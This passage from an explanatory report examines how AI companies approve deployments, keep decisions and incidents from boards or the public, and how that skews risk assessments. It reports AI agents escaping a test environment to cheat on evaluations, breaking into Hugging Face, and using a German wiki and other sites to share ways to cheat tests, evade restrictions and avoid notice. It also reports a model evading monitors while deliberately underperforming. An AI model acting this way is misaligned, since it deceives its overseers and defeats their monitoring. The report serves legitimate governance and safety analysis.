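# Accountability and disclosure when organisations keep risky AI deployment decisions secret

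## How companies decide to deploy an AI system, and who is meant to be told

A company that has built an AI model must decide, usually more than once, whether to deploy it. Deployment means putting a system to use, whether the users are the company's own staff, a small group of outside testers or the general public. An approval is the decision by a named person or body that a deployment may go ahead. The companies with the most capable models have an internal review body assess the risks before approval, or have at least promised to do so.

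They made the promise in safety frameworks, which are published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to deploy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features that several of these frameworks share, including set times for testing (during training, before deployment and after deployment) and some oversight from inside and outside the company. METR adds that each policy takes its own approach to risk. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published enough about its procedure to make a good example, but other companies' procedures differ.

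### Internal use, limited test, public release

Internal deployment usually comes first, with employees using the model for their own work, such as writing code or running experiments. A limited test opens the model to selected outsiders, and a public release opens it to customers generally. One model can be in more than one of these situations at once. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026, it at first gave the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. OpenAI had explained this two days earlier in *Path to Astra* (2026). It acknowledged that the restriction would also delay some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

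The protections depend on the kind of deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, pairs research with sandboxes (sealed computing environments), internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment with defences against misuse at scale. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Approval for staff use therefore does little to establish that a system is ready for public release, and a record that reads only "approved" omits what a later reader most needs to know, which is the kind of deployment that was approved.

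### One model from first tests to release

Astra is a useful example because OpenAI wrote about it publicly at nearly every step. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out the roles in deployment decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments, reviews a Capabilities Report with the test results and, for a model that needs special protections, a Safeguards Report on those protections and the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

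The advisory group has no veto. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group's participation, and leadership also appoints its members and chair. The chief executive therefore would not break the framework merely by deploying a model against the group's advice or without asking for it. The deployment would become a hidden decision if the company then kept it from someone entitled to know, or described it to them falsely.

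Astra's tests produced their first alarming result on 6 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded after several days of internal evaluations that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of the framework's two danger thresholds. A model meets that threshold if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools.

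For a model at the Critical level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced new controls and a partial pause, but its posts that August do not identify who judged that these controls met the standard or give a date for that judgement. There may well be a good internal answer, but only someone with access to OpenAI's internal records could give it.

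OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's own experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, a security company, found in its own tests that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, and then go through a period of restricted deployment.

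By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The Safeguards Report informed the advisory group's recommendation and then leadership's decision, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September, just under four weeks after the first warning. Automated monitors continue to read the model's reasoning and actions after release and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI concedes that they may miss misbehaviour or intervene too late, and it does not use them on one of its programming interfaces. The company also kept amending the system card through September, in one case to correct results from a misconfigured health test.

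### The written justification

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in addition to its existing Preparedness Framework, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. A later section covers the reporting duties in those laws. The new framework deals with four "systemic" risks: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. Its threshold for harm is far lower than the older framework's. It includes a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The threshold in the Preparedness Framework is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

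Under its procedure, OpenAI estimates the risk, adds safeguards, and asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable with a margin for error. If the risk is still too high, the company does not deploy the model without further measures. Otherwise, it may approve the model and documents a justification for accepting the risks, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

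Those conditions let a director or an investigator test the decision six months later, whereas nobody could later disprove a bare statement that the company judged the risk acceptable. A hypothetical justification with such a condition is "We judged it acceptable as long as the monitors catch attempts to evade them", though the framework contains no promise to publish the justifications themselves. For models under EU law, OpenAI also undertakes to update its formal report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risk, such as further training, a riskier integration into its products or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it will in any case decide every six months whether to update the report, but it considers an update unnecessary if, among other things, it plans to release a more capable model within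 a month.

A fuller version of such a justification is a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI describes safety cases as something it is working towards and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard.

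The governance framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but to internal deployment only "in some cases", with respect to the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

### The five audiences

The board, the staff, the authorities, outside assessors and the public all have some claim to hear about a deployment decision, but they receive very different information.

The board has the strongest claim to be told, since it can reverse the decision. The Preparedness Framework gives the board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and the right to review decisions and demand reports, but it does not oblige management to bring each approval to the committee. Under the governance framework, management must present only material changes to the framework itself, both to that committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. If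 the board does not ask, it could hear very little about a particular deployment without anyone breaking a written rule.

Staff must also ask for information. An OpenAI employee may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, and may report a suspected violation through an internal policy. These options help an employee who already knows that a review took place or should have taken place.

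Authorities receive what the law requires, mainly formal reports on a model's risks and notice of the more serious incidents. Some also test models themselves, acting as outside assessors, which are people or bodies that a company gives access so that they can check its safety claims. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily humans could monitor Astra's reasoning. It had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, so it made no claim about how easy the reasoning was to monitor overall. Companies have decided for themselves whether to give this kind of access, and OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek outside input. In November 2026 it went further and named four organisations as assessors who work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on the scope of their work, disputes and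 publication.

The public gets the system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the company publishes with the model. OpenAI has committed to including its reasoning for the deployment decision, with redactions where necessary. These documents can be candid. Astra's reports that the model often escaped detection by the company's monitors when testers told it to underperform on purpose and hide the fact.

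### Hidden decisions and hidden incidents

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its intended limits. A company can disclose an incident without disclosing the decision that allowed it. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment in order to cheat on an evaluation. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged having left its safeguards "intentionally not enabled" during the test. If OpenAI had reported only the break-in, its report would have been accurate but would not have revealed the decision to run the test without safeguards.

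A decision can also stay hidden when nothing goes wrong, and this case is harder to detect. OpenAI says it learns of incidents through automated monitoring, reports from employees, complaints from users, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Nearly all of these depend on somebody noticing bad behaviour or damage. If a team skips the review and the deployment goes smoothly, others will find out only if somebody recorded the omission or talks about it. The best-known example of a skipped review is a test of GPT-4 in India, which the next section recounts.

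### Three forms of secrecy, and confidentiality

Suppose a company lets its engineers use a new coding agent a week before the review body finishes reviewing it, and a manager approved this in conversation without recording it. An investigator would have no document to request and would have to rely on people's memories and on computer logs that record who used the agent but not who allowed it.

Perhaps the manager did write a memo, but the company withheld it when the board's committee asked for the file. The memo still exists, and a court order or a concerned employee can bring it out. The company may instead have told the committee about the agent but misdescribed the decision, calling it a routine software trial or moving the start date back a week. Misdescription is probably the most damaging of these, because people who think they have an answer stop asking. It is also easier to maintain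 when no record contradicts it.

Companies have sound reasons to keep parts of a deployment decision confidential from some audiences, which is different from keeping the decision secret. Astra's system card openly acknowledges several such omissions. OpenAI states that the published text summarises an internal Safeguards Report and leaves out, among other things, information that could help attackers. It withholds its detailed scenarios for biological attacks from the public but showed them to selected outside experts. It does not name the browser that Astra broke into, because the flaws may still be unpatched. Readers know what kind of information is missing and why, and people with responsibility for the decision have seen the full version.

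Those entitled to know have accepted such limits to different degrees. Directors can agree to receive a summary and keep the power to request the rest. The public's acceptance is much weaker. For example, OpenAI wrote its own rule allowing it to redact information for safety or intellectual property reasons, and readers of a system card cannot check how it applied that rule. Confidentiality towards the public is therefore justified only to the extent that the board, the authorities and outside assessors, who can see more, have adequate access.

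### Models that stay inside the company

This matters more now that companies no longer release their strongest models soon after building them. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, who said that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that some insiders want to reserve future models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, but part of the account rests on public evidence that unreleased models have produced major mathematical proofs and that some broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

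Internal models may also run with fewer protections. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that companies often had not deployed safeguards internally, and that published evaluations may not represent how staff use the models. Gioino notes that Chan pointed to no specific case. Anthropic, however, has said that its Claude models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that before the summer of 2026 the company concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it thought riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

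The usual disclosures work poorly for models deployed only inside a company. Companies publish a system card when a model launches, so a model that never launches may never have one. Customers cannot complain about a system they have never used, and an outside assessor can examine an internal model only if the company grants access. Apart from what is disclosed in legally required reports, only the people who approved an internal deployment and the staff who work with the model know about it. OpenAI did tell the public about Astra's dangerous capabilities while the model was still internal, but it was already preparing a release.

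## Decisions and incidents that companies kept back, and how they came out

Four of the best-documented cases come from OpenAI between late 2022 and late 2023, and the public knows about them mainly because the people involved fell out. In November 2023 the company's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, the board took him back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing AI company, sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its charitable mission. The trial, *Musk v. Altman*, began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and jurors heard sworn testimony from several of the former directors and executives.

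OpenAI's review body in those years was the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with Microsoft, its partner and investor. It was an internal committee, separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

### GPT-4 in India

Late in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft put a version of the model into Bing for users in India. The Deployment Safety Board had not yet evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, told the jury about the episode.

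Microsoft and some people at OpenAI knew about the test, but the directors did not. Most of the detail comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI, but accounts of her reporting differ on Altman's role. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Altman failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had gone ahead without approval. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, interprets the same reporting to mean that Altman allowed the test. The difference matters for assigning blame, but it mattered less to the directors, who heard nothing from management in either case.

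Hagey writes that OpenAI board members found out about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India by accident, when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, the company's president, had mentioned the test during the meeting. The public learned of it in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4 in India and then confirmed it.

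Campbell testified that the model tested in India did not present a huge risk. She worried about the precedent, because the company needed safety processes that it knew people were following reliably before the technology became more powerful. Thezvi sees more danger in the test, which used the Bing chatbot known as Sydney. He argues that Sydney's conversations entered the training data of later models and so plausibly affected all of them permanently. That is speculation, and it would apply to almost any widely discussed chatbot, whether or not a committee had approved it. Campbell's complaint is stronger, because nobody had completed the review that would have established beforehand that the risk was small.

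### Three enhancements and one approval

That same winter, the directors discussed three enhancements to GPT-4, which Hagey describes as "somewhat controversial". Altman told them that the joint safety committee had approved all three. Helen Toner, a director and an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, asked for proof and found that the committee had approved only one.

The directors were therefore in a worse position than with the Indian test, when they had no information, because this time they had a reassuring answer that most people would have accepted without checking. Toner's check worked because she could compare Altman's statement with what the committee had decided.

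Altman may simply have been mistaken about the status of two reviews. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's first long interview about the dismissal, given in May 2024. She said that Altman could always offer some "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each episode, but that after years of this the four directors who dismissed him could no longer believe what he told them. A single wrong statement about approvals would be weak evidence of dishonesty, and her case rests on the accumulation of episodes.

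The misstatement to the directors did not last long, but the public learned of it only from Hagey's article in March 2025, more than two years later. It is also the most thinly sourced of the OpenAI cases, because it rests largely on Toner's account, as Hagey reports it, while several people have spoken on the record about each of the others.

### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in the same interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," and she repeated this under oath in 2026. She testified that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things," according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

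Shivon Zilis, another former director, gave similar evidence. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so a juror might reasonably have discounted her testimony. But Toner, whose quarrel with Altman has a different origin, agrees with her on this point.

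This is the weakest of the four examples of a hidden decision. There is no sign that anyone skipped the Deployment Safety Board, and the product was public from the day it came out. The directors did lose the chance to ask questions before the release. Whether management owed them that chance depends on what a board is entitled to hear, which a later section covers. The fact that the directors had not known beforehand stayed hidden for about eighteen months. OpenAI did not respond when Hetzner asked for comment.

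### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyer's advice

The most contested case concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI was preparing in 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition played in court on 6 May 2026 that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared the model to bypass the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which cites The Verge's report.

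The lawyer was Jason Kwon. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's article, he denied giving any such advice. The alleged deception was therefore between executives, and the directors became involved only afterwards, when Murati told them what she knew.

She passed it to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. In the autumn of 2023 the independent directors asked him for evidence of his concerns about Altman, and he sent them a 52-page memo built mostly from Murati's screenshots. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", meaning the Deployment Safety Board. Musk's lawyers questioned him about it on 1 October 2025. OpenAI's lawyers did too, and somewhat weakened his account. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* he concedes that he never spoke to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether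 Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He now thought secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

Accounts differ on whether the model got its safety review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said in court that Altman had released it without one, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Thezvi also writes as if the company had skipped the review, and adds that skipping it would not have been a crazy decision for this model. But according to a brief summary of Murati's deposition by AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools, she made sure the model went through the safety board. If that is right, nobody bypassed the review, because Murati heard a convenient claim about legal advice, checked it with the lawyer, and sent the model to the board anyway. Her version deserves more weight than Molo's because she was there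 and he was not, although the summary is a poor source for it.

The disagreement affects how to read the testimony of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert witness. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had both released the model without review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. On Murati's account, Altman did falsely say that the model needed no review, but he did not release it without one.

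The directors kept this case secret too. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". After the dismissal the directors gave the staff almost no reasons. Thezvi thinks they were largely protecting Murati as their source, and notes that they did not explain themselves even to her when they asked her to become interim chief executive. Murati then pressed them for a fuller justification. Hundreds of employees chose a side that week without knowing about the Indian test, the two missing approvals or the dispute over legal advice. They first read about most of it in the press, many months later.

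### Altman's answer, and what the trial could settle

Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that he rejected the testimony that had portrayed him as dishonest. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Molo said that this was not his question and asked again. The German broadcaster DW records the second answer as "I do not think so."

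Altman has some support beyond his own denial. In March 2024 the board published a summary of a law firm's review of his dismissal. According to the summary, as quoted by Fortune (2024), the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor out of the company's finances or its statements to investors. The summary attributed it to a loss of trust but did not explain what caused that loss. This is compatible with everything the former directors have said, since they complained that Altman misinformed them and did not claim that a particular model was dangerous. The summary also gave the public no new information about the safety board.

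Two of the people who supplied the evidence wanted Altman back, or at least acted as if they did. Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and later said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, but also that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Campbell agreed under cross-examination that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's AI company.

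The witnesses had competing interests. Murati and Sutskever have both founded their own AI companies, and Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman. But Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) judged that neither side offered a reassuring account of how to govern AI.

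Musk had asked the court to remove Altman, who was still chief executive that September. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so a verdict for either man would not establish what Altman told the directors about three enhancements or what he told Murati about a lawyer. The testimony is still evidence on both questions, and Murati's is the most valuable because she took part in the conversation she described.

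### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, approved rules for what its chatbots could say to users. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It defined what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and help users argue that one race is less intelligent than another.

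Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Parents and the children using the chatbots did not know about the rules.

The rules became public because Horwitz obtained the document and questioned Meta about it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called those examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company's enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change some other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to provide the revised document. US Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day. Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers.

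Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of approvers. If the passages contradicted Meta's policies, reviewers from three departments and the chief ethicist either missed the contradiction or accepted it. Outsiders can raise this objection only because the approval was in writing and named the departments. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, people still disagree about whether a lawyer gave any advice.

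### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

In the next case, the company did not disclose that an incident had happened. DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. In May 2026 AI agents began using it as a message board, and over roughly two months they made more than 15,000 edits. They swapped advice on cheating in tests, getting around restrictions and avoiding notice. When the site's moderator started deleting their pages in June, they made backups.

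Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial but good. About half of them used names suggesting a link to the company, and server logs traced much of the activity to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers who found the edits think that OpenAI had given the agents difficult research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post on it.

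Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier but kept it quiet while executives dealt with that July's Hugging Face breach. Someone at OpenAI may have known sooner. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers found the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the wiki. They inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. If so, the company knew by about July and stayed silent for closer to two months than a few weeks.

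OpenAI had opportunities to speak up. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. The operator of DseWiki had spent hours cleaning up, but Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts the site, said in September that OpenAI had still not contacted him.

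Two outsiders came across the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They were Sydney Von Arx, who heads the safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher. The pair gave their report to Reuters before publishing it.

What happened inside OpenAI is in dispute. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some of the company's investigators wanted to look harder at a wider pattern of agent activity, and that others, including legal advisers, resisted. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Nolan describes the allegation in stronger terms, with executives pressing employees to keep quiet. The Reuters article does not go that far, attributing the silence to "officials" and the resistance to people who opposed a broader inquiry.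 Resisting a wider inquiry and silencing staff are both serious allegations, but they are different, and the only public evidence for either comes from anonymous sources.

Before publication, OpenAI also said that it could not respond properly to a report it had not seen, which was fair because Reuters and the researchers had declined to show it. It said that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. After publication, it classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and said that it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. It added that the industry had no standard for disclosing such things. It promised its own reporting framework but did not say what it had known about the wiki or when. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received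 an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it had received it. A later section discusses whether any law required such a report.

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's silence. A company that runs huge numbers of agents will see a lot of minor misbehaviour, and a public notice for every instance would make the serious ones harder to spot. Much of what the agents did was closer to spam than to hacking. However, one outside expert, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, thought the agents had tried to hack DseWiki itself, which OpenAI disputes.

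Nobody outside OpenAI could judge how minor the activity was. Five days after the first article, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six groups of investigators had traced the same agents to other places, including a chemistry teacher's wiki and link shorteners run by two universities. One researcher counted 18 further sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The reporters could not verify each count, but everyone they spoke to agreed that the number was above ten. OpenAI answered that its own review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face", which does not rule out a good deal of less severe activity.

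### The breach that OpenAI did disclose

The Hugging Face breach is a useful comparison. In both incidents, OpenAI's agents were working on evaluations, found a place to leave messages for one another, and used it to share ways of cheating. In the July case that place was one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services. Reuters reports that the breach went undetected for more than a week. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed that November against the leading AI companies, alleges only that OpenAI took days to discover it.

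OpenAI disclosed the July breach within the month and brought in outside researchers to examine it, on terms discussed in a later section. But it said nothing publicly about DseWiki until Reuters reported on it.

One explanation, which OpenAI has in effect given, is that breaking into a company's systems is more serious than filling up an old wiki. The other is that the victims were in different positions. Hugging Face had announced the attack itself, so OpenAI could no longer stay silent. DseWiki's operator was a volunteer with a mess to clean up and no obvious way to find out who had made it. Both explanations fit the facts, and two incidents are too few to choose between them. A serious incident that the victim never noticed would be a better test, but outsiders would first have to learn about it.

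More incidents have come out since. The advocacy groups' complaint cites news reports from September and October 2026 of an OpenAI agent getting into an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups say companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and the larger numbers may include many trivial events. According to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards.

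### Who brought the cases to light

| Case | Who was not told, or was told wrongly | How long until the public knew | Who brought it to light | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | OpenAI's directors | About 18 months | An employee told a director; a former employee told the press | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements, 2022 | OpenAI's directors | Over two years | A director who asked for proof; later a journalist | Altman denies being dishonest |
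| ChatGPT launch, 2022 | OpenAI's directors | The launch was public; about 18 months until people learned that the directors had not known | A former director | No response to Fortune |
| Advice on GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati, by her testimony | Over a year | Murati and Sutskever told directors; later a journalist | Altman denies being dishonest |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Users and parents | Unknown | A journalist who obtained the document | Meta confirmed the document and removed some passages |
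| Agents on DseWiki, 2026 | The site's host and the public | About four months from the first edits | Outside researchers, then Reuters | OpenAI likened it to cases already disclosed and denied that lawyers obstructed an inquiry |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Nobody for long, once detected | Under a month | The victim and OpenAI | OpenAI disclosed it and invited outside researchers |

All four of the OpenAI approvals came out through insiders: an employee in a hallway, directors who compared notes, and an executive with screenshots. Somebody with access to Meta's rules presumably passed them on as well. No regulator, outside assessor or published safety document revealed any of the five approvals. The two incidents came out because the agents had left traces on other people's computers, where a victim or a determined stranger could find them. Von Arx and Byrd could search the internet for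 rogue agents, but an approval leaves its traces inside the company, so no such search would have turned up the two missing approvals for GPT-4.

OpenAI's prominence in the table is poor evidence that it hides more than its competitors do. Its directors fell out with its chief executive and one of its founders sued it, so its former leaders had to answer questions under oath that their counterparts at other companies have never faced. A company that hid just as much, but whose directors and chief executive got along, might not appear in the table.

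The table also leaves out undiscovered cases, so readers cannot use it to estimate what share of hidden decisions eventually surface. The durations understate how long decisions stay secret, because the oldest case dates from 2022 and a decision kept secret for a decade from that year could not yet be on the list.

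## How hidden decisions weaken oversight and distort later risk assessments

A risk assessment is partly a forecast, and much of its evidence comes from earlier deployments. A company that has deployed several models without serious trouble will usually cite that history as a reason to expect the next one to be safe. If someone has concealed failures or deployments that skipped review, the history looks better than it was, and even an assessor who reasons correctly can underestimate the risk.

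### The argument in current risk reports

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic used the track record of its earlier models to assess whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable deployed model, had "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations. Anthropic reasoned that people had used the earlier models widely, sometimes for high-stakes work, so if one of them had been pursuing such goals, "we would likely expect to have seen warning signs indicating this". Having seen none, Anthropic concluded that its training tends to produce models without dangerous goals, and that Opus 4.6, which resembled its predecessor Opus 4.5, very probably had none either.

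The people who write a risk report can count only the warning signs that reach them, so if an incident is hidden, they can't infer from having seen no signs that there were none. Anthropic acknowledges that it needs this inference, writing that the argument "relies crucially" on experience with the earlier model that "has not presented us with any significant early warning signs".

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR argued that Opus 4.6 differed so much from its predecessor, in scale and in how Anthropic had trained it, that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. In its *Alignment Risk Update* that April, on the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again drew on the good behaviour of earlier models but gave it less weight, because the jump in capabilities was larger than between previous releases.

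The February conclusion does not depend entirely on the track record, because Anthropic also relied on tests before release and on evidence that the model was bad at hiding its goals. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The track record affected METR's judgement even though METR had read the unredacted report and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions.

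OpenAI also draws on past deployments in its risk assessments. Its governance framework lists "insights from other deployed models", post-release monitoring and incident investigations among its sources. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not state what it infers from past deployments, so it is harder to tell how much omitting an incident would matter.

The argument is stronger for public models than for unreleased ones, because customers and outside researchers can notice problems that a company would prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic does not plan to release its "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so nearly everyone who could see that model misbehave works for the company.

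### How the worst entries go missing

Before a failure can affect a risk assessment, somebody has to notice it, record it, pass it up the organisation and include it in what the assessor receives. If each step happens 70% of the time, only about 24% of failures (0.7⁴) reach the assessor, even if nobody lies. This share is the reporting rate.

Information about risks can be lost inside an organisation, as a recent incident shows. Casar (2026), one of the members of Congress who had questioned OpenAI, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that in late May an OpenAI team had observed models communicating without authorisation. By OpenAI's own account, nobody escalated the significance of what the team had seen.

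Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so no reviewer received the conversations that the filters would have flagged.

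When Anthropic found the gap, it had a model search the transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", because it had written the February report without considering these platforms and now thought other unknown gaps were more likely.

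Deliberate concealment does more damage than an accident like this one, because the person who hides a decision chooses which one to hide. A manager has little reason to conceal an approval that followed every rule, so the decisions missing from the record will tend to be worse than those that remain. But serious harm to outsiders is hard to hide, and a hidden approval may involve little danger, as Rosie Campbell said of the GPT-4 test in India. Skipped reviews, near misses and failures inside the company are the most likely to go missing, and a track-record argument depends on these early warnings.

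A skipped review distorts the record even if the deployment goes well. An assessor who does not know the review was skipped will credit the success to a process that never ran. Directors who hear of no exceptions have less reason to ask about them, and a company with an apparently clean record can more easily justify lighter monitoring of the next model. Staff then notice fewer failures, which makes the record look even cleaner.

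Secrecy also deprives other companies of information. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that OpenAI's disclosure of its July breach prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found its own models' break-ins. Casar noted that the earliest of the incidents then known had gone undetected for about three months. If OpenAI had kept its breach secret, Anthropic might still believe that nothing similar had happened to it.

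### What a clean record can establish

The effect of missing reports is easy to calculate in a simple example with assumed figures. A company reports no failures in 300 deployments, and an assessor wants to know how high the true failure rate could be.

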